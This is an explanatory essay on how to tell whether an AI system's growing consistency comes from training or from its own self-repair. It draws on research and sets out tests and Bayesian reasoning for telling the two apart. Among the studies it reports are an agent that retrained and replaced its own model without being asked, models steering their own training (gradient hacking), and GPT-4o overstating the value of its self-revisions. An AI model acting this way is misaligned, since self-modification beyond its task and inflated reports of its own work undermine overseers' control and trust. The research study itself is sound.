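# How to tell trained-in coherence from self-generated coherence in AI systems

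## What it means for coherence to be trained in or self-generated

Coherence in an AI system is agreement among its preferences, beliefs, statements and actions. Systems built on large language models, such as chat assistants and coding agents, sometimes become more coherent over time, and the cause can be hard to see from outside. Suppose an assistant compares three charities, two at a time. In March it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its preferences form a circle. In June it still prefers A to B and B to C, but now it prefers A to C. At least two causes could produce the same June answers. The company behind the assistant may have trained the model again in April and removed the circle without anyone there knowing it existed. Or the assistant may have noticed during a conversation that its three answers were inconsistent, given one of them up, and kept to that decision.

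Trained-in coherence comes from updates to a model's weights during training, whether or not anyone intended it. (The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds to any given input.) Self-generated coherence comes from deliberate self-repair, in which the system detects a conflict among its own commitments, chooses to revise one of them, and behaves differently afterwards because of that choice. An assistant that remarks on its contradiction and apologises, but repeats it the next week, has not repaired it.

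Developers can inspect and rerun training, so they have some control over the coherence it produces. A system that reconciles its own commitments after release also chooses which one to drop, and it might drop the one its developers cared about.

Coherence takes several forms. Preferences cohere when they contain no cycles. A system that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and the March assistant does not. Beliefs cohere when they do not contradict one another. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of a dry day at 50% has incoherent beliefs, because the two should add up to 100%. Conduct coheres with stated values when the system does what it professes to do. An assistant that lists candour about uncertainty among its principles but presents a guess as established fact lacks this kind of coherence, even if everything it writes about candour is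 consistent.

Coherence is different from fluency and truth. A model that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 in every conversation, and reasons correctly from that date, is coherent even though the wall fell in 1989.

### How training makes a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, in small steps:

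θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Each update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, and η sets the size of the step. Gradient pressure is the push that a training objective exerts on the weights through very many of these updates.

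Pretraining comes first, uses the most text, and produces a base model. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. That text comes from millions of authors who disagree with each other, so a base model can continue one document as a believer and the next as a sceptic. The loss does not penalise this inconsistency as long as each continuation suits its document.

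Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the same kind of loss but train on examples of good answers. In preference optimisation, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the favoured answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A company can replace one checkpoint with another without changing the product's name, so an assistant may have different weights in June than it had in March.

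Any of these stages could produce coherence that nobody asked for. Training on example answers written to a single style guide pulls a model toward a single set of views. An agent that keeps undoing its own work on a long task will usually score badly, so reinforcement learning can penalise this incoherence directly.

Numerical rewards do not by themselves rule out cycles. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, points out that reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly as a numerical function. Numerical scores cannot form a cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. But a reward function usually scores an answer *given a prompt*, and the March cycle runs across three prompts. The function can give full marks to "A" on the first, "B" on the second and "C" on the third, which would leave the cycle in place. If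 training removed the cycle without any exercise about charities, the cause was spillover, a change that training on one matter produces in matters the training data did not contain.

### Weights, context and memory

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's behaviour as a policy π_θ(· | c), a probability distribution over outputs that depends on the weights θ and the context c. If the architecture is fixed, experience can affect later behaviour only through the weights or the context. The context is whatever text the model has before it at the moment: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, documents and search results. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes outside the model that software keeps between sessions. A note has no effect until the software copies it into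 the context, so memory works through c too. But memory is worth treating separately because it can outlast the conversation.

| Where the change sits | What alters it | Where A over C would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training, or a swap of checkpoints | In every fresh conversation, with no notes or hints |
| Context | Users, operators, tools and the model's own output | Only in conversations that contain the relevant text |
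| Memory | The agent's notes, the software that manages them, people with access | In new conversations, as long as the software retrieves the note |

Context can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. With the weights frozen, adding records of earlier attempts to the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning on top of this raised it to 51.6%.

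Written memory can carry learning across episodes in the same way. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, observe that a deployed agent with frozen weights "starts from zero" when yesterday's difficult request comes back. They gave such agents an external memory that reduces each episode to plain-language rules, and success rates rose over repeated trials while those of agents without it stayed flat. Memory can also have a spillover problem. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a repair rule, learned from one family of programming problems, that later enters the prompts for unrelated ones. These experiments concern task success. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) is closer to coherence because it proposes that a deployed agent use memory to resolve conflicts in what it knows, while the base model stays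 intact.

So a deployed model with frozen weights can repair itself only through its context, through a memory, or by influencing its own later training. Suppose the assistant notices in April that its rankings form a circle. A correction made only in the conversation is lost when the conversation ends. If the assistant writes "I rank A above C" into a memory file, its June answers may be consistent, but that consistency depends on the file, and deleting it may bring back the March answers. Influence on training is slower and less direct. The assistant's transcripts might enter the training data for the next model, or developers might give the assistant part of the training work. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) had models write their own fine-tuning data and directions for the update.

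A model's weights are normally frozen, but an experimenter has to check that they are. Two experiments show that a model with the right access can change its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, blocked all gradient computation, and let it write new values by reasoning and testing. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen mathematics problems. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or broke themselves. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), the security company Irregular describes asking a coding agent to fix an application that gave wrong answers. Without being told to train anything, the agent retrained and replaced the model behind the application, which was also the model behind future copies of the agent.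 In both experiments the model was trying to improve answers, and neither experiment was designed to make it reconcile its commitments.

A model can also revise a text about itself more easily than it can change its behaviour. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, starting from an empty one, in 54 runs. Each model drafted a new prompt, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached version 101 without ever declaring itself finished, and it described its changes in glowing terms. Stroganov then sampled 20 of GPT-4o's changes and compared answers generated under the old and new prompts. GPT-4o itself judged the answers without knowing which prompt had produced which, and it could not reliably pick the better answer in any of the 20 pairs. The check measured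 only the quality of answers, and it used just one question per change. Still, it is a reason not to treat a model's announcement of a revision as evidence of deliberate self-repair, since a model can announce a revision without changing its behaviour.

### Where the idea of self-repair comes from

The idea that machines would make their own preferences more coherent predates language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He explained his reasoning in a 2008 talk on the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). His reasoning was that a system that can rewrite itself can foresee that later versions will rewrite themselves too, so it should state its present goals clearly if those changes are to serve them.

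Omohundro's example of a flaw worth removing is a preference for Memphis over New York, New York over Chicago, and Chicago over Memphis. A traveller with those preferences drives in circles, burning fuel, and never ends up better off by their own standards. Another party could also charge a fee for each leg. Omohundro backs this with the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if it maximised

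EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s_a)

where the sum runs over possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in s, and U(s_a) is the utility of what happens if it takes action a in that state. Markets and natural selection push agents toward this pattern, in Omohundro's account, but they act only on flaws that some competitor is currently exploiting. A machine examining its own structure would consider every possible vulnerability, and it would have an incentive to remove them all wherever the cost was not too high. This is a bold claim, and a useful one for experiments, because it implies that self-repair should reach places where outside pressure never did.

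A later version of the argument drops the assumption that the machine examines itself. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong and general enough optimisation should eliminate any incoherence simple enough for people to predict. This conclusion applies whether the agent optimises itself or a training run optimises it.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) distinguishes three ways that AI agents could become more coherent overall. An agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, the designers or selection process behind it may have an incentive to make it more coherent, or coherent agents may win out over incoherent ones. Self-generated coherence can come only from the agent's own reform. Design and selection produce trained-in coherence when they work through weight updates. Competition need not change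 any individual system, because customers can switch from one assistant to another.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out, as an objection, that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground, for example, may value exactly that series of twitches. Katja Grace replies that coherence concerns the fit between behaviour and the preferences that actually produce it. Consider a bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening-only access. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes. Perhaps the bot likes agreeing to things, in which case there is no problem. But if it cares about membership, better membership and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is giving away money for nothing, and its own liking for money is a reason to change.

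Grace claims only that there is a force toward coherence, of unknown strength, and notes that humans have stayed incoherent despite hundreds of thousands of years under it. The force from within also requires the agent to have some mechanism for noticing incoherence, caring about it and making changes. It takes experiments to find out whether a given language model has such a mechanism, or has preferences in the sense the argument requires.

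### What survives of the prediction

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales makes the most careful case against the older argument. He breaks it into three premises and rejects all of them.

The argument works only if every violation of the axioms is exploitable, meaning that someone could offer the agent a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. Nobody has found such a series for violations of the continuity axiom. Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble is worse. An agent that refuses to risk C at any odds violates this. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also a penny to remove a 0.01% risk. That may be foolish, but each penny removes some risk of C, so the loss is not guaranteed.

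The argument also depends on the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and Bales weighs the benefits of doing so against the drawbacks. A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, yet boards survive in highly competitive markets. Immunity to exploitative trades is of little benefit when nobody is in a position to carry them out, and a would-be exploiter can always use fraud or threats instead. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation and effort that could be used elsewhere.

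One of the drawbacks is directly relevant to the charity case. Suppose an AI has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to leave out one of its own, for example by giving the successor A ≻ C instead of C ≻ A. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which the present system considers worse. The same reasoning seems to apply to an assistant considering whether to repair itself. Each way of breaking the cycle overrides a preference the assistant currently has, so noticing the cycle does not by itself give it a motive to break it. Grace raises the same doubt in a footnote, then guesses that such agents often do want to reform.

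Bales's last objection is that the conclusion would not be informative, for the reason Shah raised. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple seems to have cyclic preferences, but its choices are consistent if it wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. An experimenter must therefore decide what counts as the same option before calling any pattern of choices incoherent.

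Bales predicts only that advanced AI will probably come closer to expected utility maximisation than it otherwise would have, mostly in situations it is likely to meet, and more so where exploitation is a serious risk. The pressure comes from human developers, selection among systems, and AI tools that help with development. Bales sets aside self-modification, which is central to Omohundro's case, because it is unclear whether to expect it. So this prediction is largely about trained-in coherence. Suppose the March assistant lost its circular preferences over three charities, though nobody was exploiting them and no training task resembled them. Bales's argument would give little reason to have expected that change, and Omohundro's would give a good deal more.

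### Systematization by training and by the agent

Neither argument describes how values would change inside a neural network. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, attempted that in *Value systematization*, a post on how an agent might come to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians are a human example, since they start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up treating most of them as applications of one principle, promoting welfare. In this process, a preference for simpler values competes with a preference for keeping existing ones. The resulting values can be more coherent but worse. In Ngo's example, an AI that values both emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might merge the two into a value of gaining influence over humans.

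Ngo mostly describes systematization as something gradient descent does to a model. Each update is small and local, which favours conservatism, and training has a known bias toward simple solutions. But he adds that the model may be "an active participant". It might think through how to trade off two goals in a new situation, and training might then distil those thoughts into its weights. Or it might work out which new values would best unify its present ones, intending for training to preserve the conclusion. Ngo classes this last possibility as gradient hacking, in which a model steers its own training.

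One commenter on the post argued that the evidence for systematization comes from humans doing moral philosophy, which has little to do with training algorithms. That leaves the explanation that "the mind itself wants to do this", which the commenter found puzzling because an agent that values X, Y and Z has no reason to start valuing some W that summarises them. It can use W as a shortcut and still care about X, Y and Z. Another reader replied that an agent with conflicting values has no settled way to choose between them, and that a capable mind will plausibly have ways to find and correct the parts of its thinking that don't make sense. A further commenter wanted to separate explicit systematization from the implicit kind. Someone torn between two moral rules may reason out a procedure, or may follow a gut feeling and let that decision reshape the rules. Only the explicit kind clearly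 involves detecting a conflict and choosing a revision.

In another reply, a commenter accepted systematization as an account of how values drift under gradient descent, but not of how they would drift under self-reflection. The commenter argued that an AI trained by reinforcement learning that suddenly became able to modify itself might change according to idiosyncratic considerations, without the guardrails that humans have. The result could still be called systematization, but the account that fits training would no longer explain it. Someone asked why not, since the account seems to describe human reflection well enough, and the thread did not settle the question. Neither side had experimental evidence. If the distinction is right, how a model's values shifted during training would be a poor guide to how the model would revise them itself.

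Ngo's distillation case falls partly on each side of that line, because the revision comes from the model's reasoning but is stored by weight updates. Any skill a model has at spotting contradictions also comes from training, so the fact that the skill was trained isn't by itself evidence against self-repair. For the charity assistant, the remaining question is whether the circle would have disappeared by June even if the assistant had never noticed it.

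## Stating the rival explanations and what each predicts

Tim Hua, an AI safety researcher, has proposed starting to measure value reflection in current models. Hua does not think shifting values are a real problem in these models yet. But the models already have value-like preferences that affect their decisions, and they can reason about where those values lead, so early experiments might yield some evidence and leave researchers better prepared. Hua suggests that values could become more systematic through the AI's own reflection or through a pressure toward simplicity in its internal representations. Since both processes lead to more systematic values, an experimenter could not distinguish them by measuring only how systematic a model's values are.

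"Trained or self-generated" covers at least five explanations, although it names only two, and an experiment can rule out one of them without ruling out the others.

### The five explanations

The developers may have rewarded consistency directly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a consistency function φ that scores the answers to related prompts together, so that training also maximises

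E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

where x₁ and x₂ are the prompts and y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers. The function can take in more than two prompts. For the three charities it could return 0 when the answers form an order and −1 when they form a circle. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, rewarded a model when its account of how it handles requests matched how it handled them, and the match improved even on categories of request that they had left out of training. The mark of direct reward is that the coherence depends on the consistency term. If the developers go back to the March checkpoint and repeat the training without that term, the circle should stay.

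The coherence may also have spilled over from training on something else. *Position* allows that global consistency may emerge from objectives that score each answer separately, if the data are regular and broad enough and the model is expressive enough. *Self-CTRL* holds that self-consistency does not generally emerge from standard training. Both can be right if spillover happens only in some cases. In one clear case, reported in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model only to make choices on behalf of fictional characters, and its stated preferences came to match its choices too. The correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.83 between two checkpoints. Spillover would show up as a change that arrives with a new checkpoint, on a subject that neither the training data nor any conversation had raised.

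A third possibility is that the model inherited the order from its pretraining text. If most of what people have written about the three charities favours A, a model may learn to rank A first from that text alone. In that case, the base model should already have the order. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their models described their own choices better than chance before any training on the characters, and they suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. The models they started from may already have gone through post-training, so this doesn't show which stage the common sense came from. Inheritance cannot explain a real change between March and June, but it can explain an apparent one if badly worded questions in March hid an order that was already there.

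The assistant may also have no settled ranking and work one out each time someone asks. An assistant that judges charities by cost per life saved would reach the same order in every conversation, just as two people who add up the same bill separately get the same total. If the operator added that criterion to the system prompt in June, or gave the assistant more room to reason, the circle could vanish even though the weights hadn't changed and no one had noticed the circle. This explanation predicts that the ranking depends on context, so the circle may return if the operator removes the criterion or the extra room. Context can also make the assistant less coherent. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes beliefs that drift as a conversation grows longer, with no adversarial prompting and no parameter update.

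Finally, the assistant may have repaired itself. In this case, it noticed the circle on a particular date and gave up its preference for C over A. This explanation predicts that its later choices depend on which preference it gave up. If it had given up A over B instead, its June answers would put B first, then C, then A.

Direct reward, spillover and pretraining all produce trained-in coherence. Fresh computation doesn't fit well under either "trained-in" or "self-generated". Training produced the skill, but no weight update had to rank A above C, and no conflict was detected. The explanations can also combine, since a model might get half of an ordering from training and repair the rest itself.

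### Four conditions for deliberate self-repair

Research on introspection in language models faces a similar problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that training data include demonstrations of introspection, which give models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents" whether or not they are. Lindsey therefore sets criteria that a convincing performance alone cannot meet. A working test for deliberate self-repair can do the same with four conditions:

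1. The system detects a conflict among its own commitments.
2. It revises at least one of them.
3. It later behaves coherently because of that revision.
4. Nobody told it to check, and no training rewarded this particular fix.

Experimenters have to judge detection mostly from behaviour. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reflection as identifying an inconsistency, halting the current line of reasoning and revising selected steps, and adds that how models detect inconsistencies remains poorly understood. A reasonable behavioural standard is that the assistant names the three rankings that clash and doesn't also flag sets of rankings that are consistent, since flagging every set would not show detection. Lindsey excludes cases in which a model works out its internal state by reading its own earlier output, because that is not introspection.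 Tests of self-repair don't need to exclude these cases, because a model that finds a contradiction by rereading its output has still detected it.

Revision means changing a commitment. The assistant can reverse one of its three preferences or qualify one, for example by preferring C to A only during emergencies. A qualification counts only if it determines which option the assistant prefers in future cases, which "All three have their strengths" does not.

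The causal condition is the hardest to establish. Lindsey's grounding criterion requires that a model's description of an internal state would change if the state were different. A model can correctly describe itself as a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) because training taught it to, without inspecting anything. Similarly, the assistant could announce that it now prefers A to C, and then choose A only because an update had already given it that preference. So the experimenter has to ask what the assistant would have chosen if its revision had gone differently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's criteria. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal link between a model's internal state and its report, to distinguish introspection from mimicry of how people talk about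 themselves.

The condition also requires a change in conduct. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a model states with those it expresses when advising someone, with and without a structured reasoning step, and finds that the reasoning can fail to make the two match. Conversely, an agent can deny that its position has changed while it allocates resources differently, as AIhub notes.

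The last condition differs from the others because an assistant that finds and fixes its circle on request has still repaired something. But the request helps the assistant detect the circle, and rewarding the fix during training can produce the same result without any detection. Hints count as requests, including a system prompt instruction to be consistent or a user asking "are you sure?"

The experimenter should also decide what counts as "this particular fix" before looking at the results. Training that rewarded A over C clearly counts. Training that rewarded consistent rankings of restaurants is harder to classify, and training that rewarded a general habit of catching contradictions is harder still. Some would say that this last case undoes the whole distinction between trained-in and self-generated coherence.

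### The objection that training produced the disposition

The objection is that a model's response to any text depends on its weights, and training set all of them. Post-training also rewards something very close to self-repair, because a model that catches its own mistakes scores better on programming and mathematics. Some developers ask for consistency directly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to try "to be consistent" and to accurately predict its own behaviour when asked. It also tells Claude to treat ethics as an open inquiry and to take moral intuitions seriously even when they resist systematic justification. Training of this kind could shape both how readily a model reconciles its commitments and when it leaves them unreconciled.

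So when the assistant notices its circle and breaks it, it is doing what training made it do. This is true even if nobody rewarded this fix, because a reward for repairing contradictions in general covers each specific repair. In the same way, a developer who trains a model on a million sums also trains it to answer other sums. Self-generated coherence would then be trained-in coherence that appears later, and no experiment could separate the two.

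The premises are largely true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument confuses why the assistant has a disposition to repair contradictions with why its preferences changed in this instance. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, calls the answer to the first kind of question a structuring cause and the answer to the second a triggering cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever the installer did to make a drop in temperature turn on the heater rather than the washing machine. The temperature drop still made a difference, even though the installer's wiring explains why it had that effect.

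Training is the structuring cause of the assistant's disposition. What triggered the change in its preferences is still an open question, and experiments can address it. Let N = 1 if the assistant notices the circle in April and N = 0 if it doesn't, and let K stand for coherent rankings in June. Write do(N = 0) for an experiment that prevents the noticing, perhaps by keeping the three rankings from ever appearing in one conversation. If spillover removed the circle, then

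P(K | do(N = 0)) ≈ P(K | do(N = 1))

because the update would have come anyway. If the assistant repaired itself, then

P(K | do(N = 0)) < P(K | do(N = 1))

All four probabilities depend on training. The objection shows that training influenced the outcome, but it doesn't show that the influence bypassed the noticing, which trained-in coherence requires. Similarly, in the case of the sums, training explains why a model can add, and the numbers in the question explain why it answers 685 and not 12.

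Omohundro predicted that capable systems would seek coherence whatever their training, and the reply doesn't show this. If post-training instilled the disposition, we can learn about post-training from a thousand genuine repairs, but very little about a general drive. Testing for a general drive requires base models and good records of what the training rewarded.

The reply also does not show that the assistant acted for a reason, since a thermostat's behaviour has triggering causes too. Dretske hoped to use structuring causes to explain how beliefs can influence behaviour, but Ludwig argues that this fails. On Dretske's account, an internal state counts as a belief only once it has come to control behaviour, so its being a belief cannot explain how it gained that control. Ludwig also observes that we could explain a person's actions by citing their reasons even if they had existed for only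 five minutes and had no learning history. This somewhat helps the reply, because it suggests that an explanation in terms of reasons need not compete with one in terms of training. But the distinction between causes does not settle whether the assistant had reasons in that sense.

A more practical worry is that noticing the circle might trigger the repair while training determines which preference the assistant gives up. For example, post-training might have left the assistant with such a strong preference for A that it ranks A first every time it reflects on the charities. To test this, an experimenter could run the same checkpoint through many versions of the April conversation, each with different facts about the charities, and record which preference the assistant gives up. If the facts make no difference, the assistant's reflection mostly applies a preference that training put there.

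### When training reinforces a model's own reflections

Reinforcement learning can mix the two sources within a single update. A model usually writes out some reasoning z before its answer y, and the grader may score only the answer. In its simplest form, the update follows the gradient

∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) · ( ∇ log π_θ(z | x) + ∇ log π_θ(y | x, z) ) ]

where x is the task and R(y) is the reward. The first term in the inner brackets makes the reasoning more likely whenever the answer scored well, though nobody graded the reasoning. Suppose the assistant is allocating a donation budget during training in April. It writes that its rankings form a circle and that it will drop C over A, and the budget it then produces earns a high score. The update reinforces the remark together with the budget, and by June the assistant may prefer A to C in every new conversation, without writing anything about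 circles.

*Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* proposes that when a model voices its motives during reinforcement learning, rewarding the output also strengthens those motives. A follow-up, *Character training induces motivation clarification*, reports an early result in which training GPT-4.1 toward a particular character brought out the habit of voicing motives. If both are right, training leads a model to voice its motives, and the voiced motives then steer further training.

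Two experiments show how a model's contribution can differ from that of its training. In one arm of *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues had a model state a rule for its own conduct and then rewarded it for following the rule. The model wrote the rule, but all the pressure to follow it came from the reward, so the result fails the fourth condition. (A reader who replied to Hua suspects that people do something similar without a grader, by putting a pattern of feeling into words, coming to identify with the words, and eventually feeling what they describe.) In *Value Dynamics*, a judge repeatedly chose which of a small model's answers the model would train on next, and the model's measured value moved to roughly the average of the answers the judge kept. When a judge selects the answers, a model's authorship of its own training data is weak evidence that it decided how its values would change.

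For the donation budget, an experimenter could repeat the April training three times from the same checkpoint, using the recorded transcripts and the same rewards. One run keeps the assistant's remark about the circle, another deletes it, and the last edits it so that the assistant drops A over B instead. If all three runs end with A over C, gradient pressure was enough. If the circle remains when the remark is deleted, and the edited remark produces the order B, C, A, the assistant's revision set the direction and training stored it. Calling that result mixed would be more accurate than calling it trained-in or self-generated, because the coherence is stored in the weights and will survive the loss of every memory file, but it would not exist in that form if the assistant had not noticed the circle.

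### Predictions for four tests

Four tests apply to all five explanations. The first looks for coherence on untouched dimensions, where no training objective rewarded consistency. The second compares base models with post-trained ones. The third, unprompted flagging, checks whether a model points out its own contradiction without being prompted to check. The fourth, persistence, checks whether a repair still governs behaviour in later, separate sessions. The entries below assume that only one explanation is at work.

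| Explanation | Untouched dimensions | Base against post-trained | Unprompted flagging | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | Little gain far from what the reward covered | Gain begins with the consistency reward | Not needed | Lasts in new sessions, even with an empty memory |
| Spillover | Gain, probably larger near the trained matter | Gain begins with training on something else | Not needed | Lasts in new sessions, even with an empty memory |
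| Pretraining | Coherent where the pretraining text leaned one way | Base model already coherent | Not needed | Lasts in new sessions, even with an empty memory |
| Fresh computation | Coherent wherever the model can work out an answer | Gain follows reasoning skill | Possible, but later answers don't depend on it | Returns only when the context supplies the same considerations |
| Self-repair | Gain where the system noticed a conflict, and not elsewhere | Gain can appear with no change of checkpoint | Comes before the gain and concerns the same items | Lasts as long as the record of the repair, and ends if someone deletes it |

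No single column separates all five rows. Spillover and self-repair can both produce coherence on untouched dimensions, so a gain there is evidence against direct reward but does little to distinguish the other two. Persistence is also ambiguous unless the memory is cleared, because trained-in coherence lasts at least as well as a repair does. The persistence entry for self-repair assumes frozen weights, because deleting the record won't remove a repair that has entered the weights through later training.

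Self-repair predicts that the contradictions a model flags will match the ones that later disappear. Flagging alone is not quite proof of self-repair, because a model rewarded in training for pointing out contradictions may do so fluently and change nothing afterwards.

### How far a result should move the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. For a result E and explanations H₁ and H₂ it is

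LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

and the odds after seeing the result are the odds before it multiplied by LR. Suppose an experimenter begins by thinking spillover four times as likely as self-repair to have removed the assistant's circle. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each probability takes the results in the rows above it as given.

| Result | Probability if self-repair | Probability if spillover | LR | Odds of self-repair to spillover |
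|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 to 4 |
| The order covers a subject that no training touched | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| The assistant flagged the circle unprompted in April | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 1 to 1 |
| It flagged the circle again in a reworded test | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 |
| The circle returned when the experimenter deleted the April note | 0.70 | 0.07 | 10 | 12 to 1 |

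The result on the untouched subject moves nothing, because both explanations led the experimenter to expect it. It may still feel like strong evidence, especially to someone who had only direct reward in mind as the alternative. If direct reward gave that result a probability of 0.10, the ratio against it would be 8. But "trained-in" covers several explanations, and its likelihood is a weighted average of theirs:

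P(E | trained-in) = Σ wᵢ · P(E | Hᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of the trained-in probability that explanation i held beforehand. If direct reward and spillover held equal shares and pretraining held none, the average would be 0.45 and the ratio about 1.8. An experimenter who forgets spillover would report 8.

The reworded test adds little evidence, because a model that flags a contradiction in one wording will usually flag it in another, whatever removed the circle. Most of the second result was therefore predictable from the first. Given what the experimenter already knows, the correct ratio for the second result is 1.2, which leaves self-repair at about 55%. It would be a different mistake to treat the two results as independent. On its own, the reworded test would have had the same probabilities as the original flagging result, 0.60 and 0.15, and so a ratio of 4. Multiplying the two ratios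 would give 16 and put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. Ten more rewordings would add very little. Deleting the note would be much more informative, because the two explanations predict different results even once the assistant has flagged the circle.

The same arithmetic applies to negative results. If the assistant had not flagged the circle in April, the ratio would have been 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, and the probability of self-repair would have fallen from 20% to about 11%.

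## Measuring coherence well enough to see it change

The March circle consisted of only three answers, so an experimenter has to establish that it was real before asking why it had gone by June. Language models can answer the same question differently on different attempts, and their choices often depend on which option comes first. Either effect could create a circle in March, or remove one in June, without any change in what the assistant prefers.

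### Forced choices, cycles and fitted utilities

In a forced choice, the experimenter describes two options and tells the model to reply with the label of the one it prefers. The model has to pick one even if it is indifferent. The experimenter puts each question in a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may match them. Then the experimenter swaps the order of the options and repeats everything several times.

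Suppose an experimenter did this with the three charities, asking each question ten times in each order. The numbers are invented.

| Comparison | Wins when listed first | Wins when listed second | Share of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, both months | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.80 |
| B over C, both months | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.70 |
| A over C, March | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.40 |
| A over C, June | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.90 |

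The assistant's majority choices form a circle in March but not in June. The March circle depends on the comparison of A with C, where the assistant mostly picked whichever charity was listed first. If the experimenter had always listed A first, A would have beaten C in eight cases out of ten and there would have been no circle.

Twenty answers is also a small sample. If the assistant's true rate of choosing A over C stayed at 0.40, a second run of 20 would still put A ahead about 13% of the time, and the circle would seem to have disappeared. With a single answer, the chance is 40%. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.60 from an even split takes about 200 answers, at the usual standards of a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

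When there are many options, the experimenter samples sets of three and counts how many form a cycle. A model that chose between each pair by coin flip would produce eight equally likely patterns for each set. Two of those patterns are cycles, so the rate expected by chance is 25%.

Cycle counts ignore how strong each preference is. The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, uses that information too. It treats the utility of an option x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

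P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed shares. If one set of utilities predicts the choices well, the choices are close to a single ranking.

You can do this by hand for the charities if every variance is ½, which makes the denominator 1. The inverse of Φ then turns each share into a gap between two utilities. A share of 0.80 gives a gap of 0.84 between A and B, and 0.70 gives a gap of 0.52 between B and C. Together they put A 1.37 above C, so A should beat C 91% of the time, but in March it did so 40% of the time. The least-squares utilities for March are 0.20 for A, −0.11 for B and −0.09 for C. For June they are 0.71, −0.11 and −0.60.

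| Comparison | March observed | March predicted | June observed | June predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In March the fitted utilities predict the wrong majority for two of the three pairs, and in June they reproduce every share to within about a percentage point. But three comparisons are too few for a proper test, because the fit used all of them. With more options, the experimenter can fit the utilities to some pairs and check them on the rest.

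### Coherence that rises with scale

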